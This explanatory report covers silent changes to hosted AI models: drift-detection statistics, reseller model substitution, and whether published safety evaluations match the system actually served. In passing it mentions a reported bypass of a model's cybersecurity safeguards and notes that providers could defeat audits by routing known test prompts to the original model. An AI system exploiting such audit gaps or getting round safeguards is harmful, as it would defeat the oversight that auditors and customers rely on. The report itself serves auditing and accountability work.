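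Disclosing each intervention helps attackers find the trigger by trial and error, but a provider can make that harder without misleading anyone. Anthropic now charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It also keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests. These measures burden honest customers too, but those customers know about them. On balance, the case for disclosure is stronger, and OpenAI's approach with GPT-5.6 suggests that a provider can screen dangerous requests openly.

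### When the threshold moves

A visible safeguard can still change after customers have tested the service. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 because of a US export control order, which followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. When Anthropic restored access on July 1, it added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

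In August Anthropic made a change in the other direction by rewriting the rules for its biology classifier and retraining it. This reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By then, the requests that still fell back went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The model was called Fable 5 throughout, and Anthropic's warning that classifiers can change behind a fixed identifier covered all these changes.

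The effect on a customer could be as large as that of a new model. Suppose an app for biology students had fallback turned on and 40% of its answers came from Opus. If its fallbacks fell by 85%, that share would drop to 6%, and 34% of the app's answers would come from a different model than before. Most of those answers would probably improve, but the developer could no longer rely on earlier tests to know how the app behaves. A developer of accounting software might not have noticed the same change.

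Benchmark scores can change in the same way. If a stricter classifier flagged 100 instead of 50 of the 1,000 tasks in the earlier example, and both models kept the same success rates, the score with fallback answers would fall from 79% to 78%, and the score with refusals counted as failures would fall from 76% to 72%. Only the score on unflagged tasks would stay at 80%. Anthropic dated its classifier changes but did not give the classifiers public version numbers, so evaluators have to give the test date to record which safeguards were in place.

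Providers have good reasons not to announce every change in advance. If a provider announces that it will close a gap next week, attackers could exploit it before then. A provider that has just discovered a serious bypass may also need to act within hours. Classifiers change often, and customers would stop reading the notices if there were too many.

These reasons justify delaying notice of an urgent change, but not withholding it. A provider can announce a planned change before it takes effect and an urgent one on the day it is made. Customers mainly need to know which subjects are affected and how the rate of refusals or fallbacks has changed, so the provider doesn't have to publish the threshold itself. Anthropic gave a figure for its August change, though its help page dates the classifier update to August 6, a day before the announcement. It announced the July classifier a day ahead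 but said only that the classifier would flag harmless requests "more often", so developers had to measure the increase themselves.

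## How is drift measured, and how much has been found?

Providers rarely publish the size of a change, so most public knowledge of drift comes from outsiders who compared a model's answers at different times or from different sellers. The early comparisons were crude, but later ones can detect changes too small for any reader to notice. Researchers have now run these later comparisons on hundreds of *endpoints*, meaning particular models on particular companies' servers.

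### Two releases of GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same eight sets of questions. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. The results, in percent, were:

| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number (accuracy) | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
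| Counting "happy" numbers (accuracy) | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions (share answered) | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Opinion surveys (share answered) | 97.6 | 23.4 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Questions that combine several facts (exact match) | 1.2 | 37.8 | 22.8 | 14.0 |
| Writing code (share that ran as delivered) | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| US medical exam (accuracy) | 86.6 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 54.7 |
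| Visual puzzles (exact match) | 24.6 | 27.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |

The headline result was that GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version did, and its responses averaged 638 characters. The June version usually gave only its answer, and its responses averaged 3.9 characters. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March version's accuracy by 24 percentage points and made almost no difference to the June version's.

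Chen and colleagues compared two dated releases that OpenAI offered at the same time. Their results show how much a new version can differ from one released three months earlier, but they are not evidence that OpenAI altered a fixed snapshot. A developer who had pinned the March version would have seen none of these changes.

The first version of the paper reported an even steeper fall in GPT-4's score on 500 prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But because all 500 numbers were prime, a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases neither version carried out the divisions needed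 to check.

Their wider objection was that readers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities from a first, very expensive stage of training. Companies then fine-tune it regularly, which can change how it responds to a given prompt without removing the underlying ability. In the code test, for example, the June version added text around its programs, and the study checked only whether the output ran exactly as delivered, not whether the code was correct.

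Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the 84% and 51% come from this larger set. The March version correctly labelled 97.6% of the primes and 70.4% of the composites, while the June version correctly labelled 2.4% and 99.8%. The June score was therefore about what guessing would give, as the critics had argued, but the March version did better than guessing "prime" every time. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

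The critics were right that these results don't prove a loss of capability. They also accepted that this does little to reassure customers, because a prompt that stops working can break a product whether or not the model has lost capability.

GPT-4's March and June versions gave different answers to more than 60% of the prime-number questions, a difference that is easy to tell from noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Kaplan also describes a later study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through one API name that the provider could point to newer versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

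### Comparing whole answers

Detecting smaller changes requires a statistical test. Suppose a tester has 250 answers from last month, 250 from today, and a measure of the difference between the two sets. In a *permutation test*, a computer mixes all 500 answers, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the difference between those, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If the model hasn't changed, the difference between the original sets should be similar to the differences between the random ones.

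The *p-value* is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the observed one. A tester working at the 5% level declares a change when the p-value is below 5%, and so wrongly declares one in about 5% of tests on an unchanged model. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two answers are. Theirs lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. The difference between sets A and B is then the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

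MMD = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If two answers match at 30% of positions on average, whether they come from the same set or different sets, the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If answers from the same set still match at 30% of positions but answers from different sets match at only 25%, the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1.

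The standard version of the test collects about ten short continuations of each of 25 Wikipedia passages from both models being compared. With that many samples, it had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked (changed so that the text carries a hidden statistical pattern). It did much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples.

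In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the team could run its own copy for comparison. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from that copy: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost between $0.14 and $0.93 at the most expensive endpoint.

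Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The researchers disclose this connection and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

The audit shows that endpoints with a Llama name did not always behave like Meta's weights. It compared each host with a reference at one point in time, so it did not measure drift. The same test can measure drift if the tester uses an endpoint's earlier answers as the reference.

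Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would flag an unchanged model. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host.

### One token an hour

Repeating a long test every day is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper proposes a much cheaper method that uses *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the leading tokens' chances of coming next, which some APIs return along with the answer.

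The method sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidates for that token. It repeats this several times in each of two periods, averages each candidate's log-probabilities within each period, and takes the mean absolute difference between the periods. For example, if one candidate's average moves from −1.20 to −1.30 and another's from −2.50 to −2.70, the result is 0.15. Log-probabilities also vary somewhat when the model hasn't changed, so a permutation test is still needed to judge whether 0.15 is unusual.

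Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five open models and tested how well three methods could tell the copies from the originals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, log-probability tracking scored 0.92, a quiz of 100 algebra questions scored 0.88, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.67. Tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a type of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, because it changes the model so little. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14 for tracking, $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for the quiz.

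The team then sampled 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if the result rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. They made up most of the sample, but their rate was also higher. Based on the figures by provider, open models had about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year and closed models had 0.3. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. That fits the OpenAI manager's statement that the company doesn't silently change models in its API. It also suggests that most of the backend changes in the `system_fingerprint` survey had little effect on answers, although that survey took place in a later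 period.

These results cover only part of the market. Log-probabilities were available from 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. Terms of service may also discourage outside testing, as Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers restrict benchmarking or competitive use.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), by several of the same researchers, describes a newer method that works without log-probabilities. It finds *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely output. At a low temperature, even a slight change in the weights breaks the tie and noticeably changes how often each token appears. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints at 34 providers, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the best alternatives that use only text.

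A very short prompt can reveal a change in the weights because fine-tuning and quantization usually affect the whole model. It is much less useful for detecting changes that depend on the prompt's subject. For example, the stricter self-harm classifier that blanked the clinic's letters would be unlikely to block a reply to the prompt "x".

### Monitoring around the clock

Leshin and colleagues built a system called Stability Monitor that needs only ordinary text answers. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, with many repetitions of each prompt in a fixed set, and converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. For each prompt, it then calculates the *energy distance* between the new answers and a baseline:

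E = 2 × (average distance between new and baseline answers) − (average distance among new answers) − (average distance among baseline answers)

This is closely related to the kernel formula but uses distances instead of similarities. The system adds up the results across all prompts and runs a permutation test. It also combines evidence from successive rounds, so a change too small to establish in one round can eventually raise an alarm.

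After an alarm, the latest answers become the new baseline. This makes each change easier to date, but a customer still needs a fixed baseline.

In controlled trials, Leshin and colleagues altered a model on their own server while the monitor ran every hour. The monitor raised an alarm in the next round when they switched to another model family, a newer version, different serving software or an 8-bit copy of the weights. It took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They don't give a price, but running a round every four hours would take 4,800 requests a day, compared with 24 for hourly log-probability tracking.

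They also monitored Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at several hosts. In November 2025 Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while nearly every round at DeepInfra raised an alarm. DeepInfra had passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests in 2024, so a host's record with one model may be a poor guide to its record with the next. A host can also trigger constant alarms without constant updates if it spreads requests over different kinds of machines.

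An alarm at another host, Parasail, led to one of the few confirmed findings in this field. In December 2025 the company told the researchers that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

### Resellers

The largest discrepancies so far have appeared among unofficial resellers. Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish this problem, where a seller substitutes another model, from drift, where the provider still considers the model the same. Similar tests can detect both.

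OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in some countries, and many researchers there use resellers that don't disclose where their access comes from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services that researchers had used for 187 academic papers. They tested eight model names at each of three services with LLMmap, a tool that asks a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 46%, matched a model other than the one claimed:

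| Model claimed | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek V3-0324 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |

Some of these cases are more suspicious than others. A reseller could save a lot of money by answering GPT-5 requests with GLM-4-9B, a small open model. It would have no obvious reason to supply GPT-5 to someone who had paid for GPT-5-mini, so that match may be an error by the tool or the reseller. DeepSeek itself had pointed `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner` to the same model since August 2025, so those two endpoints may have had the right weights with long reasoning switched off. In a controlled trial, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that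 rate, about one of the 11 failures would be a false alarm.

The fingerprints were also a poor guide to performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its claimed identity at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions but 11 points lower on competition mathematics, so testing on a single benchmark can miss a substitution.

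A seller can also change a model's answers with a hidden system prompt. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to five open models without changing the weights. Model Equality Testing detected a difference in 10 of 15 trials. For three of the five models, it detected a difference even when the system prompt was a single space.

Their own test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as different calendar programs, and records which one it chooses. With 20 such choices repeated 50 times each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and flagged only one of the 15 trials with added prompts. The test is less reliable when a seller mixes models. In one experiment, a simulated seller passed by using the genuine model for half the requests.

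Wang and colleagues call the 10 flagged trials false positives. That is correct if "the same model" means the same weights, but if it means the same behaviour, Model Equality Testing was right to flag them, because the answers had changed. The distinction matters in practice, since 44% of the 75 OpenRouter endpoints the researchers checked did not follow the model's official prompt format, in some cases because the host had inserted hidden instructions. The researchers also bought access to nine OpenAI models through OpenRouter, and all nine matched OpenAI's own API in the tool-choice test.

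By October 2026 an audit could cost less than five cents. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to make five simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, 50 times each. Different models tend to favour different answers, so the tallies help to identify them. For four current models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and more than 99.5% of the verdicts were correct.

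The method can also estimate what share of requests a second model answered, which could help customers check how often fallback occurs. In simulations of an even split between two models, the typical error was about 6 percentage points. But the audit is very sensitive to settings. When Miao and colleagues gave DeepSeek's model a system prompt asking for direct answers or a particular format, it failed at least 99% of audits even though the underlying model was the same.

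### How many prompts does a test need?

Customers often want to know whether their success rate has fallen, which can take many more prompts than finding out whether anything has changed. Suppose the old version passes 90% of a team's prompts and the new one passes 87%. If the team gives each version a separate random sample of prompts, the number needed per version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

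where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to a power of 80%. This gives 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 prompts for each version.

The team can do better by giving both versions the same prompts. Suppose 5% of the prompts newly fail and 2% newly pass. The pass rate still falls by 3 points, but only the 7% of prompts with different results contribute to the uncertainty:

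n = 7.85 × 0.07 / 0.0009 ≈ 610

The more closely the two versions' results agree, the fewer prompts a paired comparison needs. If the results were unrelated, they would differ on about 20% of prompts, and pairing would not reduce the number needed. Small changes also take many prompts to detect. Finding a fall from 90% to 89% with separate samples would take nearly 15,000 prompts per version.

Rewording a question adds less evidence than asking a new one. Kaplan tests models for traits such as self-interest with 30 questions, each in six wordings. Because a model tends to respond similarly to all six, Kaplan counts them as 30 independent questions, not 180. Kaplan first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and can then detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the model, not from the AI judge that graded its answers, so adding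 questions helped more than improving the judge would have.

Even a large sample can miss a narrow change, like the one to the clinic's overdose letters. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned models and found clear shifts in two of seven traits, but the combined score did not move. A significance test might not help the clinic either. If four of its 200 letters newly fail and none newly pass, an exact test gives a p-value of 12.5%, which is not significant at the 5% level. But if staff rerun those four letters ten times each and get a blank every time, the problem is obvious.

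Test settings can also affect whether drift is detected. After Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on partly harmful medical advice, its answers looked normal as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave clearly worse answers. A team that tests at one reasoning setting and runs its product at another could miss such a change.

Regular testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, a daily test of a model that never changes will raise about 18 a year (365 × 0.05), and the first will probably come within two weeks. A team could wait for two alarms in a row, which would reduce the number to about one a year if each day's errors were independent. They won't be if the team compares every day's answers with the same unrepresentative baseline, so measuring the baseline more carefully helps. Miao and colleagues collect 1,000 answers per question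 for their baseline and 50 for each audit.

Another option is a stricter threshold. A daily test with a significance level of about 0.014% would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, but detecting the same 3-point fall would then take about 1,700 paired prompts a day instead of 610.

Stability Monitor uses *e-values*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, so it doesn't need a fixed number of tests. In the simplest version, the monitor multiplies the e-values from successive rounds and raises an alarm if the product reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts.

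### What a detected difference leaves open

Detecting a difference doesn't identify its cause, because new weights, a hidden system prompt and a replacement machine can all produce the same p-value. For one of their 37 suspected changes, Chauvin and colleagues saw that the text of the tokens had changed but the probabilities had not, which they attributed to a superficial change in how the host handled tokens. Most cases offer no such clue, so establishing the cause usually takes the provider's own records or technical proof of what the server is running, such as hardware attestation.

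A low p-value does not mean that the difference matters to a particular user. With enough answers, a test can detect a change that nobody would notice. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming tasks. A customer who gets an alarm from a cheap general test still has to run their own prompts to find out whether their product is affected.

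A provider that knows the test prompts can defeat any of these tests by sending those prompts to the original model and other requests to a different one, so finding no drift does not prove that the model is unchanged.

Intent is even harder to establish. Anthropic's server bugs in 2025 could have triggered the same alerts as a deliberate switch to a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues call some resellers' claims deceptive, but specify that this means the evidence points to a different model from the one advertised, and that it doesn't establish the operator's intent. A reseller that buys its access from someone else may not know which model it is selling.

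The companies could answer many of these questions but don't always. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

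## Can a safety evaluation be tied to the model being served?

A published safety evaluation is evidence about the product on sale only if the provider is still serving the configuration that the evaluators tested.

Suppose an evaluator sends a service 1,000 dangerous requests. The model refuses 900 and a safety classifier blocks 80 of the remaining 100, so 20 requests (2%) get a harmful answer. A month later the provider loosens the classifier because it was blocking too many harmless questions, and it now blocks only 40 of those 100. The number of harmful answers triples to 60, although the weights and the model's name are the same. The published 2% is still correct for the configuration the evaluator tested, but the provider no longer serves that configuration.

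Some evaluation results carry over to a changed system better than others. A new classifier doesn't affect measurements of what a model can do with its safeguards switched off, though further training might. Refusal rates are more likely to change because they depend on almost every layer of the system.

### Bound and unbound claims

A public warning about a flaw in ordinary software lists the affected versions, so users can check whether they are running one of them. Ristea and Mavroudis set out what would make a claim about a hosted AI model equally checkable.

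Let i be a model identifier, and let c be one occasion on which someone uses it, with a particular time, user and region. The *resolution* r(i; c) is the configuration that the identifier leads to on that occasion. If it leads nowhere, for example because the provider has retired the model, the resolution is written ⊥. The *context* C is the set of all the occasions that a claim should cover. The identifier has *referential stability* over C if

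r(i; c) = s for every c in C

This condition holds when everyone in the context who uses the name reaches the same configuration, s. A claim about the model is *bound* if the condition holds and s is not ⊥, and *unbound* otherwise.

Whether a claim is bound is a separate question from whether it is true. "This service stops 98% of dangerous requests" asserts both that some configuration stopped 98% of them and that people who use the name will reach that configuration. A careless evaluator could get the first assertion wrong even if the service never changed. In the example above, the first was correct, but the second became false when the provider loosened the classifier. The second is also harder to satisfy in a wider context, so a claim about one afternoon in one region may be bound when the same claim about a year of worldwide use is not.

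Ristea and Mavroudis count only material differences as failures and consider only configurations "relevant to some class of security claims", which relaxes a condition that would be very strict if read literally. An auditor could therefore ignore a new batch of identical servers, but would have to decide beforehand which components matter. For instance, the classifier matters to a claim about refusal rates but not to a claim about which abilities the weights contain.

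The definitions are most useful for an auditor who tests a model before release. The provider gives the auditor private access to a configuration, s₀, and the auditor certifies that it meets a safety standard. Customers will rely on the certificate when they use the public service, so C has to include all their requests from launch onward. Before launch, the provider might train the model further, rewrite the system prompt or adjust a classifier. The certificate is bound only if the public identifier leads to s₀ at launch and for as long as anyone relies on the certificate.

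An auditor can't check whether the model being served is the one that was evaluated, because the API returns only text and whatever the provider chooses to report. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the auditor can either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system. With quarterly audits, a change made the day after one audit could go unexamined for nearly three months.

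### Which Grok made the images?

From late December 2025, people used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images, many of which appeared publicly on X. Ristea and Mavroudis cite this scandal as an example of referential failure. They write that it is unclear which model version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem, and conclude that this effectively broke the audit trail.

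The first official statements support them. Neither Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, nor the European Commission named a model version. Ofcom (2026) referred to the "Grok AI chatbot account" when it opened an investigation into X on January 12. Two weeks later, the Commission announced its own investigation in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) and referred to "Grok's functionalities".

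A much more detailed account appeared in June, in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). People could reach Grok in three ways: through the @Grok account, which replies publicly on X, through a chatbot inside X, and through a separate app and website. In July 2025 xAI had replaced its image model, Aurora, with one called Grok Imagine in all three, so Grok Imagine must have made the images. The Commissioner gives these dates for what followed:

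- **December 23–24:** xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other users' pictures.
- **December 28:** X and xAI began to investigate.
- **January 8:** xAI introduced measures to stop @Grok from making sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people, and limited image generation through the account to paying subscribers.
- **January 14:** xAI applied the same measures against deepfakes to the chatbot inside X and to the separate app and website.

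Ristea and Mavroudis are therefore only partly right. Outsiders know which model was involved, and the repairs the companies described were to the safeguards around it. But the Commissioner's timeline gives no version number for Grok Imagine, so it is unclear whether xAI also changed the weights. The dates also show that for six days in January, people using "Grok" got different safeguards depending on where they used it.

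The companies' own risk assessments did not match the product either. X's privacy assessment covered Aurora, and X did not add Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the switch. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, which it considered another way to reach existing features. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because images made through @Grok in a public thread are public by default. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) adds that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act mentioned Grok. Better version numbers would not have solved this problem, since Aurora and Grok Imagine already had different names.

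Version records matter more for checking whether a repair works and lasts. US attorneys general wanted assurances that xAI's safeguards were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced", according to the D.C. Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images Generated By Grok*. The last two terms amount to a demand that the safeguards stay stable over time and across users. X told the Canadian Commissioner that its measures had roughly halved Grok's violations, but the original total was unclear, and xAI gave no figures for its separate app. The Commissioner found that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked, and left the complaint unresolved.

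The other investigations have been slow. In February 2026 Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, so any decision about X will cover only part of what people call Grok. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the case in October, and in early December Vergnolle described the European Commission's case as undecided.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

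Grok is an unusually bad case. Abraham and Bucknall looked for the same gap at nine model developers and seven hosting companies. Their *Silent Updates Scorecard* has 29 questions on topics including version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, plus four questions for hosts only. One rater scored every company using public documents and ordinary API access. A second author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, justified the scores. They consulted many of the documents in May 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.

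The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta had the lowest score, with 8 points, and OpenAI the highest, with 23. The answers to individual questions are more revealing:

| What the developer does publicly | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
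| Documents an identifier that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot by a pinned identifier | 1 |
| Ties its content policy to particular model versions | 0 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

Most developers do publish serious safety work, but outsiders can't connect it to the service they are using.

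Anthropic is the only developer that names the evaluated snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall consider even this a partial success. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. A regulator who wants a cautious estimate may prefer the highest score, but it doesn't describe the model that customers get.

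OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for several variants, including `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. The API offers dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor who wants to check them can't tell from the card which one to test.

Even if the auditor guesses correctly, the name in the `model` field of the API's reply is only OpenAI's own statement. The auditor can't confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match those in the evaluation. Nor can the auditor tell which content policy applied to the evaluated system, because OpenAI's policies cover the whole service. OpenAI plans to retire the original GPT-5 snapshots in December 2026, after which API customers will no longer be able to test them.

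OpenAI could have closed the first of these gaps by printing one identifier in the card, but confirming what the servers are running is much harder.

The total scores deserve less weight than the two zeros in the table. Questions with numerical answers, such as the length of notice before retirement, can earn up to three points, while naming the evaluated snapshot earns one, so OpenAI could come first without naming it. Another rater might also have scored some answers differently, and Abraham and Bucknall did not measure agreement between raters. They checked the zeros more carefully, searching archived pages, technical references and system card appendices for counterexamples. Even so, a zero means only that they found no public evidence, and a company may still keep good records internally.

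The paper also contains small inconsistencies:

- The text states that four developers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but the tally beside it is three.
- OpenAI ranks above Cohere with 62.2% against 62.9%, because the ranking uses points and Cohere, which was not scored on the chatbot questions, had fewer points available.
- One passage gives `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias, although a later passage correctly treats Claude 4.6 identifiers as fixed.

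None of these affects the finding that outsiders can't confirm what any of the nine developers is serving.

### One name at several hosts

The problem grows when several companies sell the same model. In the example at the start, the model answered 100 of the 1,000 dangerous requests without a classifier, and the first version of the classifier reduced this to 20. If one host used that classifier and another used none, the first would give harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests and the second to 10%, even though the weights were identical. An evaluator who published either figure under the model's name alone would mislead the other host's customers.

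Testing a GPT-5 model on Azure may give different results from testing it on OpenAI's own API, because the Azure test also measures Microsoft's default content filter, which OpenAI's API doesn't have.

Numerical precision is harder to check. Together AI discloses that it serves `gpt-oss-120b`, an open model from OpenAI, in MXFP4, a format that stores numbers in about four bits each. Groq serves the same model without disclosing the precision. An evaluator who tested one version has no documented basis for applying the results to the other, although the two may behave the same. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, Together's disclosure is evidence that hosts can publish this information.

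Hosts also update and retire models on different schedules. Cohere removed `command-r-03-2024` from its own API in September 2025, while Amazon's Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026. Groq automatically routes requests for some older Llama identifiers to newer variants, so an evaluator who repeats a test under the old identifier may be testing a different model.

The scorecard's host scores won't help customers much with these differences, because six of the seven hosts received three points out of four and Fireworks AI received two.

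### Three ways to prove what is running

A provider could give outsiders better evidence in three ways, which differ a good deal in strength and cost:

| Method | What it can establish | Whom outsiders must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Two sets of files are identical | The host, to run the files it lists | Low |
| Signed attestation | An answer came from a particular configuration | The chipmaker, and the provider to set up the system honestly | Special hardware, engineering and management of keys |
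| Zero-knowledge proof | An answer came from a particular model | Whoever confirms that this was the evaluated model | Extra computation for every answer |

Replicate's identifiers are already content hashes, and it keeps old versions available. An evaluator can publish the hash with the results, and a customer can later request the deployment with that hash. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the evaluator can then verify that the evaluated and served deployments are bit-for-bit identical, which is slightly too strong for someone with only API access. A matching hash shows that Replicate is offering the same deployment, but the customer still has to trust that Replicate's servers are running it.

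A hash also covers only the data used to calculate it. A hash of the weights doesn't cover prompts or classifiers, so it would have stayed the same while the number of harmful answers rose from 20 to 60. A provider could reduce this problem by publishing separate hashes for the weights, system prompt, classifiers and settings at the time of the evaluation. Outsiders could then see which component had changed without seeing its contents, as long as the provider kept the list honestly.

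Signed attestation depends less on the provider's word. It uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine, and works in five steps:

1. The provider loads the model into the protected environment and commits to its weights and serving configuration.
2. The hardware produces a report that links a signing key to that exact configuration.
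3. The auditor saves the report while evaluating the model.
4. After release, the software in the protected environment signs each answer with its key.
5. A customer checks the signature and compares the current report with the one the auditor saved.

This would solve most of the pre-release auditor's problem. Customers could check the signature on every answer, so a provider could no longer pass by sending only the test prompts to the original model.

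Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. A provider can also change the classifier or router without changing the attestation report if that component runs outside the protected environment. But a report that covers everything will change whenever the provider updates its serving software, perhaps as often as OpenAI's backend codes did. Auditors would then need a list of approved configurations and a rule for adding new ones without repeating the whole evaluation.

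The cost is hard to estimate. Ristea and Mavroudis give no figures, but they expect attestation at commercial scale to need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a system for managing keys that does not yet exist for AI services.

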